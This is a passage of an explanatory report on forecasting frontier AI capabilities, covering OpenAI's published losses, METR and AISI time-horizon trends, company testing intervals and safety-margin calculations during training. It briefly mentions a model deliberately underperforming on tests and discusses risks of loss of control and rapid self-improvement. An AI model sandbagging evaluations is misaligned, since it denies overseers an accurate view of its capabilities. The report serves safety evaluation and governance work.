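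The error of about two percentage points on four of the benchmarks is in the share of models below the curve, not in their scores. If 2% of models were supposed to score above the curve and 4% of newer models did, the error was two points, whether those models beat the curve by a little or a lot. The S-shaped curve had an average error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a rule that ignored compute and gave every model the same top score. Compute helped, but the crude rule was already fairly close by this measure.

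The study's most useful result for safety may be that pretrained models scored close to the best post-trained ones on knowledge tests such as MMLU-Pro, but far below them on hard maths and instruction-following. Larger pretrained models also sometimes scored lower than smaller ones, whereas the best post-trained scores rose more steadily with compute. If dangerous tasks follow the same pattern, a developer could probably predict what a model will know about pathogens more easily than whether it can carry out a long cyberattack, because the attack depends more on post-training.

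### OpenAI's published losses

In November 2026, OpenAI published a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that gave losses for its pretrained models going back to GPT-3.5 and proposed an industry limit based partly on loss. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed snapshot of company code that it had kept out of training.

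Each probability in this table is e^(−L), where L is the loss. It is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the correct tokens.

| Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Model | Abilities that OpenAI ties to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation; it was the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
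| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Recent models | "Transformative" abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A model OpenAI did not name | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | None yet | Unknown, but OpenAI expects further transformative abilities |

Equal drops in loss don't bring equal gains in capability. The loss fell by 0.08 between a model that could hold a conversation and one that could reason in steps. A drop half that size, from 0.80 to 0.76, reached the model that began to settle research questions. Across the whole series, the typical probability rose from 37% to 47%, which would look like a minor improvement to anyone who saw only the numbers.

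OpenAI concedes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at those levels of loss. It matched abilities to losses after seeing what the models could do. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, said that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which losses.

The match between loss and milestones could be looser than it looks in the table. Between 2022 and 2026, OpenAI also improved its post-training and tools, and let its models use more computing to answer a question. Any number that fell steadily over that period would line up with the same milestones. thezvi accepts that OpenAI's mathematicians saw a sudden improvement, but doubts that the lower loss necessarily caused it. OpenAI could run a better test by listing, before its next model reaches 0.70, the tasks it expects the model to solve and to fail. It did something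 similar for GPT-4's coding scores in 2023.

Raschka would have liked to see the losses plotted against training compute. OpenAI plotted them against dates, so outsiders can't use the chart to check whether a curve fitted to smaller runs would have predicted the losses.

### Three flat years

The strongest evidence against relying on loss alone comes from OpenAI's GPT models. thezvi points out that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years later. Over much of that time, OpenAI's models improved greatly at maths, coding and using computers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found large gains on the leading benchmarks from GPT-4 to GPT-5, as it had from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

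Most of the improvement came from post-training, especially from RL that taught models to reason at length before answering. When OpenAI launched o3, it showed scores on a maths competition rising from roughly 26% to 88% as RL compute grew about 10,000-fold. A developer watching only the pretraining loss would have missed this improvement. OpenAI acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its loss.

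Pachocki answers that pretraining creates abilities and later training draws them out. On this view, GPT-4 could already reason in steps to some extent, and OpenAI's staff noticed this and built RL methods to strengthen it. The RL research described earlier gives the idea some support. Cheng and colleagues argued that RL mostly makes a model choose its successful strategies more often, and Shen and colleagues found that chess models with a lower pretraining loss were better after RL.

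A developer can't read a model's abilities from its loss, because post-training methods invented later can add to them. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, followed 18 months later. A prediction made in 2023 of what a model with a loss of 0.91 could do would have been wrong by the end of 2024. A developer setting a limit on dangerous abilities would have to allow for post-training methods that don't exist yet.

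If Pachocki is wrong and RL adds abilities the model didn't have before, the developer would need a separate forecast for RL, where existing methods are less reliable.

### Problems with the measurements

Part of the flat stretch may also come from a change in OpenAI's tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens. The company changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published numbers don't correct for this. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how much text each token covers. If a new tokeniser splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token is harder to guess on average. An equally good model's loss then rises from 0.91 to about 0.96, which would hide a real improvement of 0.05.

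Measuring loss per byte of text instead of per token would avoid the problem of comparing models with different tokenisers. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested this when he published a loss of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft could compare the two because it used OpenAI's tokeniser and OpenAI gave it access to the test data. Other developers don't have the data, and most use a different tokeniser.

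thezvi also reports that OpenAI admits the held-out text is small, and that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the series is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but thinks it is possible. A small test set doesn't make the comparisons useless, since every model faces the same text and an unusually hard passage is hard for all of them. The greater risk is that OpenAI has used this measure to judge its research for years. If staff keep the training changes that lower the loss on one small sample of code, they will gradually favour changes that suit that sample.

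Code is also a narrow test of general ability. OpenAI left GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of the series because their training text makes their performance on code a poor guide to their other abilities. Comparisons between later models could have the same problem if OpenAI changed the share of code in their training text, since a model trained on more code would have a lower loss on this test even if it were no better at biology.

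Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this code, so it is hard to say how close the 0.68 to 0.70 window is. Under the formula L = L0 + a × C^(−b), with b = 0.15 as in the invented example earlier, going from 0.76 to 0.69 takes about 8 times as much compute if the floor L0 is 0.50, and about 46 times as much if it is 0.60. Better algorithms could reduce either figure, and OpenAI attributes the steep fall in its losses during 2026 mostly to long-running research and investment in compute. OpenAI expects that as its models approach the floor, the loss will fall more slowly and each small drop will bring a larger gain in ability. It doesn't know which abilities will appear in the window, and says that it may not be testing for them today.

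## Forecasting the next model from past models and expert judgement

A scaling law mostly predicts loss, and only a developer can train the series of small models needed to fit one. Outsiders forecast without access to anyone's training runs. They give each new model the same tests when it comes out, plot the results against release dates, and extend the line to the date when they expect the next model. A developer can do the same before it has settled the details of a run.

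### METR's time horizon

The best-known series of this kind comes from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. AI agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark the answers. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It then gives the model tools, uses a few practice tasks to adjust the setup, and runs the model six times on each task in the main set. Staff check the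 runs for cheating.

METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results. It can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

- P(t) is the model's chance of finishing a task that takes a human time t.
- h is the 50% horizon, because P is one half when t equals h.
- k is how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, reports that METR's 50% horizon for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes. This implies that k is about 0.8, so the curve gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 26% chance on an eight-hour one.

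A model that succeeds half the time on a group of tasks may benefit from retrying only some of them. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker who can easily retry gains only on the tasks with mixed results.

Finally, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, using the models that were the best when they came out. The slope gives the doubling time. METR chose exponential growth because it fitted the models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a fixed date. It rejected a curve that levels off because growth had shown no sign of slowing, and until growth slows, small changes in the early data would give very different estimates of the ceiling.

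### AISI's cyber tasks and Epoch's index

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking skill in a similar way. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates of the time needed for the others. It reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

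AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new models. This limit understates what the newest models can do, and AISI says they benefit most from a larger allowance. The results therefore measure progress under fixed conditions, but a developer worried about attackers needs to know what a model can do with all the tokens an attacker could buy.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader because it combines many benchmarks. It estimates an ability score for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark at the same time, so two models can be compared even if they weren't run on all the same benchmarks. A point on the index has no direct meaning, so forecasters often convert scores into time horizons. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule,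 if the index rises 15 points a year, the horizon doubles about every four months.

The conversion helps where METR has no measurement, and METR doesn't promise to test every important model. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks 30 to 40 hours long. His estimate relies on the index and on the conversion still holding for tasks longer than those METR had measured.

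### Carrying a trend forward

Suppose the best current model has a horizon of 12 hours and a developer expects to finish its next model in six months. If the horizon doubles every D days, then after d days it will be

12 × 2^(d/D) hours.

METR (2026) published three doubling times in January, which differ only in how far back the fitted line starts.

| Doubling time | Basis | Horizon after 6 months | Horizon after 12 months |
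|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | 50 hours | 206 hours |
| 4 months | Round figure, close to AISI's reading of METR's later data | 34 hours | 96 hours |
| 131 days | METR, models since 2023 | 32 hours | 83 hours |
| 196 days | METR, models since 2019 | 23 hours | 44 hours |

Changing the starting date roughly doubles the six-month forecast and makes the twelve-month forecast nearly five times as large. The doubling time is in the exponent, so an error in it has a larger effect on longer forecasts. A developer planning a year ahead therefore faces much more uncertainty than one whose model is nearly finished.

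The right window depends on whether the faster growth since 2024 will last. Developers started spending much more on RL around then. They could raise that spending faster than their total budgets while it was a small share of the total, but they can't do so forever, which is a reason to expect capability growth to slow. AI systems are also speeding up research, which is a reason to expect the opposite. Another weakness of the short window is that it contains few models. METR gave a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but none for the doubling time since 2024.

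The choice of tasks also affects the slope. When METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models were mostly the same. Its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it estimated would take eight hours or more.

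ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how the trend is affected by uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is nearly five months of progress if horizons double every four months. The slope of the trend may therefore be good enough for judging how fast models are improving, but the date on which one reaches a given horizon remains uncertain by several months. He couldn't test whether METR had used stronger professionals on the harder tasks, which could also change the slope.

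In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether the same proportional increase in task length is always an equal step in difficulty. He re-estimated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the growth since GPT-4, whose horizon was under 4 minutes, came from this easier range and can't be repeated.

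### How the forecasts have done

In November 2025, AISI estimated that its cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI had never called its trend a prediction, and it warned that the two models might be an isolated break. Still, anyone who had planned around the November estimate would have prepared much too late.

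METR's long-run trend was too slow as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes on METR's newer tasks. The trend, a doubling every 196 days, would have put Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, at just under 160 minutes. METR measured 320, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729.

Some forecasters expected too much. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had found it plausible that horizons would reach 8 hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, put the 80% horizon at about 4 hours by the end of 2025, and a commenter in tdo's thread took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against it. According to Naam, though, METR's measure reached 4 hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, only months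 behind the scenario. By November 2026, the scenario has models finishing tasks that take people months, far beyond anything METR has measured.

METR then ran out of long tasks, and in May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing suite. AISI had the same problem. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of 8 hours or more on every attempt. Both organisations could tell that the new models were better, but not by how much.

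METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that METR added longer tasks and found that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish work that takes a person about a week. The doubling time was roughly 3.6 months.

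This allows a rough check on the January doubling times. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours, and OpenAI began releasing Astra seven months later, in September. Growth from 12 hours at METR's three doubling times would have put Astra at 62 hours (using data since 2024), 37 hours (since 2023) or 25 hours (since 2019). If a working week is 40 hours, the estimate using data since 2023 was closest. The comparison covers only one model, measured on a changed set of tasks and reported second-hand, so it doesn't show that the same window will do best next time.

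A trend that accurately predicts test results can still mislead about how well AI does real work. Naam compared such trends with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted the figure upward, and 9 minutes long at Google. The horizons that forecasters inferred from Epoch's index were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

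Results on longer tasks look less flat. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

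Naam's discount matters most for forecasts about AI doing research, where the goal is often vague and someone has to judge the result. I wouldn't apply all of it to forecasts about hacking, where success is usually as clear as it is on a benchmark.

### Asking experts

People can account for factors that a fitted trend line leaves out, such as a chip shortage or a new training method. Panel organizers ask many people for a date or a probability and usually report the median.

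The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Its panel underestimated progress on a coding benchmark, and the institute wrote in 2026 that recent results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

Specialists closer to the companies also underestimated progress in 2026. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't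 expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Greenblatt's forecasts in 2025 had leaned too high.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR qualified its finding by warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It saw no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

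The report changed opinions quickly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, who saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster killing very large numbers of people within six months. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, now expects AI to start rapidly improving itself in 2027 after all. Most people in AI safety still think such extreme risks are more likely to be years away. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi thinks many of those who changed their minds were responding to evidence they should have accepted months earlier.

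These statements are hard to use in a decision about a training run. "Reasonable chance" could mean 5% or 40%, and nobody can score it afterwards. The forecasters also know one another and were reacting to the same report, so agreement among five of them is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent forecasters. Anthropic had redacted from that report most of the evidence METR found most useful.

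### One planned run

A trend line through record-setting models estimates how capable the best model from any company will be on a given date. A developer needs a forecast for its own model, which may not set a record. For example, on METR's current tasks, OpenAI's o3 from April 2025 has a horizon of 121 minutes, while Claude Opus 4, released a month later, has a horizon of 101 minutes.

Forecasting from the date also assumes that compute and methods will keep improving at their usual pace. The trend line doesn't account for a developer saving up chips for a run ten times larger than its last, or for a new training method. A forecaster in early 2024 would therefore have had to guess that reasoning models were coming, and when.

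A forecast that is accurate for one checkpoint of a model can be too low for a later one. AISI got better results from a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview than from an earlier one. The later checkpoint completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and another simulated attack, which no model had previously completed, in 3 of 10.

Developers have an advantage over outsiders because they can include unreleased models in the trend. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026. Adding new internal models raised the estimate of its acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times, and thezvi argues that with public models alone one could still claim that progress had hardly sped up. To forecast a particular run, a developer would probably do better to start from its latest internal model and adjust for planned changes than to read a value off the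 public trend.

### A forecast that could support a decision

To decide whether to start a training run, a developer needs the probability that the finished model will cross a named threshold. Even the best single guess, such as "the horizon will be about 34 hours", isn't enough.

Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards for any model with a horizon of at least 40 hours. Its current model has a horizon of 12 hours, and the next is six months away. Staff think doubling times of 89 days, 4 months and 196 days are equally likely. They also find that, even with the right doubling time, the actual horizon is within a factor of 1.6 of the forecast only about two-thirds of the time. If those errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the next model's chance of reaching 40 hours is 68%, 36% or 12% for the three doubling times respectively, and 39% on average.

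The developer can weigh a 39% chance of crossing the threshold against the downsides of waiting. If it had used only the 4-month doubling time and ignored the errors, it would have predicted 34 hours and concluded that the model would stay under the threshold.

How much to trust the probability depends on the forecaster's record. One common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 39% scores 0.37 if the model crosses the threshold and 0.15 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. A single score is very little evidence of skill, so the forecaster needs many of them. A developer that trains four major models a year would need five years to collect 20 forecasts about one threshold. It could build a record faster by also forecasting ordinary test scores,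 although doing well on those doesn't prove that it can forecast dangerous abilities.

Forecasts are also hard to apply to real thresholds because most companies write them in words, such as whether a model can help an expert create a new biological threat. Nobody has established which time horizon or index score corresponds to that ability. AISI says it can't tell from its evidence when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

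In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) proposes that companies state, before a frontier run, the capability level they expect and whether it will approach a risk threshold. They would also disclose the expected dates, compute and training data. Governments could check whether the forecast is consistent with the other disclosures. For example, a company that reports a very large amount of compute but expects modest capability would need to explain the mismatch. After training, anyone with the forecast could compare it with the test results. Companies may object that the information would help competitors, and Belfield suggests giving the sensitive parts only to governments or other trusted bodies.

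He argues that the companies should already have these predictions. Sixteen of them promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to assess risks across a model's life, including, as appropriate, before and during training. Yet no developer or institute appears to have published, before a training run, the probability that the planned model would cross a named threshold.

A few forecasts have come close to predicting, before training, whether a particular model will reach a danger threshold. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding scores, but it did so during the training run, and coding scores aren't a danger threshold. In its evaluation of GPT-5, described in *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR considered whether near-future models could pose a risk of catastrophic loss of control, but that was a judgement about a class of models. Anthropic forecasts its future models' scores, and uncutnews.ch's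 *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's November report, lists those forecasts among the data that Anthropic showed METR. If Anthropic released the old forecasts once the models were out, outsiders could check their accuracy.

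## Testing a model while it is still being trained

Once a training run is under way, the developer can test checkpoints of the model itself instead of extrapolating from other models. Each test measures the model at one point in the run, so the developer still needs to forecast its capabilities, but only as far ahead as the next test.

### From a saved copy to a decision

The developer first chooses what will trigger a test. Some developers use growth in effective compute, while others test after a fixed time or at a stage such as the end of pretraining. A compute trigger lets developers detect growth within a run. With a time limit, they can also detect improvements from better tools and prompting after training has ended.

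Testing a model each time its training compute grows by a fixed multiple leaves long gaps late in a run. Suppose a run lasts 90 days at constant speed, and the developer counts only that run's compute. If the developer tests at every doubling and finishes with a test on day 90, the two tests before that come at a quarter and half of the total compute, around day 22 and on day 45. If it tests at every fourfold growth instead, it goes almost ten weeks without a test before day 90.

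When a test is due, engineers copy the checkpoint and fine-tune the copy to follow instructions, use tools and stop refusing dangerous requests. Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which METR quotes in its comparison of company policies, required at least this and told staff to allow for any fine-tuning, tools and expert prompting a realistic attacker could use. OpenAI (2023) went further in the draft of its Preparedness Framework, which planned to fine-tune a separate version for each kind of misuse, without any safeguards, and to treat the results as the "worst known case".

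Staff run the quickest tests first. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that the large developers set up to share safety practices. According to its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), developers can finish mostly automated benchmarks within days. Tests of the specific skills that novices lack and would need to make a weapon can take a couple of weeks when a model is close to a threshold, or longer if the first results look worrying.

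Some developers also track loss and benchmark scores continuously, and investigate when a model departs from the pattern of earlier generations. Unexpectedly low scores are worth investigating too, because the test setup may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

Finally, the developer compares the score with its threshold. Training usually continues while staff test a checkpoint, so by the time they have the result, the model in training is stronger than the one they tested. The developer therefore acts at a score below the threshold, and the gap between the two is its safety margin.

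### The intervals companies have promised

The first company policies set numerical intervals for testing. OpenAI's 2023 draft called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from the same year, set a three-month interval and a buffer of six times the effective compute. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests every time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

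Anthropic had difficulty keeping to these numbers. In October 2024, it disclosed on its policy page that it had finished its latest tests three days late (Anthropic, 2026). It extended the interval to six months because it thought rushed staff would be worse at drawing out what the model could do. In one field, it had also not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques couldn't give confident predictions that far ahead, so it had relied on past observations and rough estimates.

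Later versions are less numerical.

| Policy | When the developer tests or reports |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, draft of December 2023 | Before, during and after training, including at every growth in effective compute of more than two times |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Before covered deployments; also on a checkpoint that OpenAI selects, if its forecasts suggest a severe risk during development |
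| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | Full tests after fourfold growth in effective compute, or after six months of better fine-tuning and other elicitation |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | A public risk report every three to six months, plus an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use is significantly riskier than those already analysed |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, 2025 | A risk assessment for the first external deployment; capability tests may follow the end of a pretraining or post-training run |
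| Microsoft, as of December 2025 | During pretraining, after it and before deployment, then at least every six months |
| Naver, as of December 2025 | Every three months, or sooner if performance has grown sixfold |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now sets reporting deadlines that depend on whether people are using the model, so a model that is still in training and not yet used for work doesn't trigger any of them. Anthropic can still test its checkpoints, and probably does, but under these rules its staff decide when. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets the company decide whether a checkpoint needs testing. OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

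The companies had a reasonable argument for dropping the numbers. When OpenAI introduced version 2, it explained that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A rule that counts only training compute would miss such improvements, so OpenAI promised more automated tests that it could run more frequently. But if a developer chooses its own checkpoint, outsiders can't tell whether it is late. In 2024, Anthropic had a fixed deadline, so it could report that it was three days late.

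Governments haven't filled the gap in testing during training. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise to run lighter tests at "appropriate trigger points", which they can define by time, compute, development stage or other measures. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model, and to send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

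### Calculating the safety margin

The calculation is simple if the developer knows how quickly the model is improving. In an invented example, a test score rises by 6 points each time effective compute doubles, and the developer's threshold is 100. The developer thinks better prompting, tools and fine-tuning could add 8 points to any score its staff measure, a difference called the elicitation gap. The run's effective compute grows by a factor of 1.5 while staff wait for test results.

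The highest score at which the developer can safely continue is

S = T − G − s × log₂(r × w)

- T is the threshold, 100.
- G is the elicitation gap, 8 points.
- s is the number of points gained per doubling, 6.
- r is how many times effective compute grows between one test and the next.
- w is how many times it grows while staff wait for results, 1.5.

If the developer tests at every fourfold growth, r × w is 6, which is about 2.58 doublings, or 15.5 points, so the developer has to stop at 100 − 8 − 15.5 = 76.5. If the developer tests at every doubling, r × w is 3, which corresponds to 9.5 points, so the developer has to stop at 82.5.

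To see why the fourfold schedule needs such a low limit, suppose a checkpoint scores exactly 76.5 and the developer continues. At the next test, after fourfold growth, the model scores 88.5. By the time the results arrive, the main model has improved further and would score 92. Closing the elicitation gap could raise that score to 100, so the developer learns only at the last possible moment that it must stop.

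The developer can also pause the run while it waits for results, which makes w equal to 1.

| Growth between tests | Highest safe score if training continues during tests | Highest safe score if training pauses |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 76.5 | 80.0 |
| 2 times | 82.5 | 86.0 |
| 1.5 times | 85.0 | 88.5 |

Frequent tests let a developer train for longer. Suppose a model scores 66 at its first test. On the fourfold schedule, it scores 78 at the next test, and the developer has to stop. By the time the results are in, the run has used 6 times as much effective compute as at the first test. On the doubling schedule, the model passes with 72 and then 78, and the developer has to stop only after it scores 84. By the time those results are in, the run has used 12 times as much effective compute as at the first test, and the model would score 95.5 even with perfect elicitation. The doubling schedule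 therefore allows twice as much effective compute, but it needs two more rounds of tests.

How much training compute grows while a checkpoint is being tested depends on how far along the run is. If the tests take 14 days and the run proceeds at constant speed, compute grows by a factor of 1.5 for a checkpoint from day 28, but only 1.23 for one from day 60. A developer that assumes 1.5 throughout pretraining will therefore be more careful than it needs to be towards the end. It shouldn't use the smaller factor for RL, where scores may rise much faster for the same compute.

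The estimate of 6 points per doubling could be wrong. If the model actually gains 9, a checkpoint that passes with 76 on the fourfold schedule could reach 107 before the developer learns that it must stop, and one that passes with 82 on the doubling schedule could reach 104. Both overshoot, but testing more often reduces the overshoot and gives the developer more scores from which to notice that its estimate was wrong. Chance can also shift a score by a few points, so a careful developer would lower the maximum passing score to allow for that.

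Anthropic's old buffer matches this example, since growth of 4 times between tests and 1.5 times during the wait multiplies to 6 times. The company couldn't reliably establish that buffer in practice. In 2024 it considered the risk minimal because abilities were rising fairly smoothly with scale, but it warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

A threshold of exactly 100 is also simpler than most real thresholds, which are described in words. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling out that a model had reached it was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

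### What a checkpoint can hide

A pretraining checkpoint hasn't been through its long reinforcement learning run yet. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a benchmark may give a developer little information about an early-stage model before fine-tuning, and that it is hard to extrapolate a finished model's abilities from early snapshots. The light fine-tuning that staff apply for a test makes up only part of the difference in ability between the checkpoint and the finished model.

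A developer can use the previous model to estimate how much the remaining post-training will add. Suppose that model scored 50 on a dangerous-capability test after light fine-tuning and 63 after full post-training. The developer could add 13 points to the new checkpoint's score. But this estimate is only good if the two models get similar post-training. If the developer plans ten times as much RL for the new model, 13 points is probably too few. OpenAI's RL results for o3, described earlier, show how much a large run can add.

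People also keep finding ways to improve a model's capabilities after its training ends. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement as each technique, such as better prompting, access to tools or fine-tuning. Most techniques matched more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

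In the invented example, the 8-point elicitation gap corresponds to only 2.5 times the compute. A gap worth five times the compute would be 14 points, which would lower the stopping score on the fourfold schedule from 76.5 to 70.6. A gap worth twenty times would lower it to 58.6. These factors make 8 points look optimistic, but a developer shouldn't apply them directly, because they come from older models, each tested on a benchmark that suited the technique, and a good test already includes some of these techniques.

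Nobody appears to have published a comparable conversion for the models of 2026. Newer evidence suggests the gap hasn't closed. AISI's fixed token allowance, described earlier, understates the capabilities of the newest models most. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI treats any single elicitation attempt as a lower bound on what people will eventually get from a model. Anthropic's 2025 policy counted six months of elicitation improvements in calendar time because the company had no measure of their effect.

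Staff can also leave out methods that already exist. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests hadn't used basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk that it had greatly underestimated the model's abilities was low. These techniques were well known and need few resources, so someone who stole the model would have tried them.

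The safety-margin formula is hard to apply to abilities that rise late in training. It assumes a steady gain per doubling, which staff can estimate only once scores have started to change. A model might pass a long task 0% of the time at three checkpoints in a row and 20% of the time at the fourth. Staff could not calculate a margin from the first three results, though the step-by-step tests described earlier may reveal a slope they can use.

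This makes a growth trigger riskier for some abilities than for others. If an ability has risen by a similar amount at each test, a fourfold interval with a proper margin may be enough. If no checkpoint has shown an ability, the developer would do better to test often, or to assume that the ability could appear before the next test and have the safeguards ready.

### Looking for signals inside the model

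Researchers hope to find changes inside a model that precede a change in what it can do. The clearest demonstration comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues trained it on some of the possible pairs of numbers to add the two and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The network soon memorised those pairs but did badly on the others for a long time, then improved on them quite abruptly.

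The researchers worked out the trigonometric method that the finished network had learned for the sum, then measured how much of that method was present throughout training. It formed between about the 1,400th and 9,400th passes through the data, while the network's answers to new pairs were still poor. A developer watching only the scores would have seen no sign of it for most of that time.

However, Nanda and colleagues could build this measure only because they already understood the finished network. A developer that wanted early warning of an ability to exploit software would need to know beforehand what that ability looks like inside a model. It might learn this from its previous model, if the new one develops the ability in the same way.

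Some internal changes give no warning of a new ability because they appear at the same time as it does. Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads, which are parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. They form abruptly, early in training, at about the same time as the model gets much better at using the text it has been given. Induction heads help explain this improvement, but a developer would probably see the better scores as soon as it could detect the heads.

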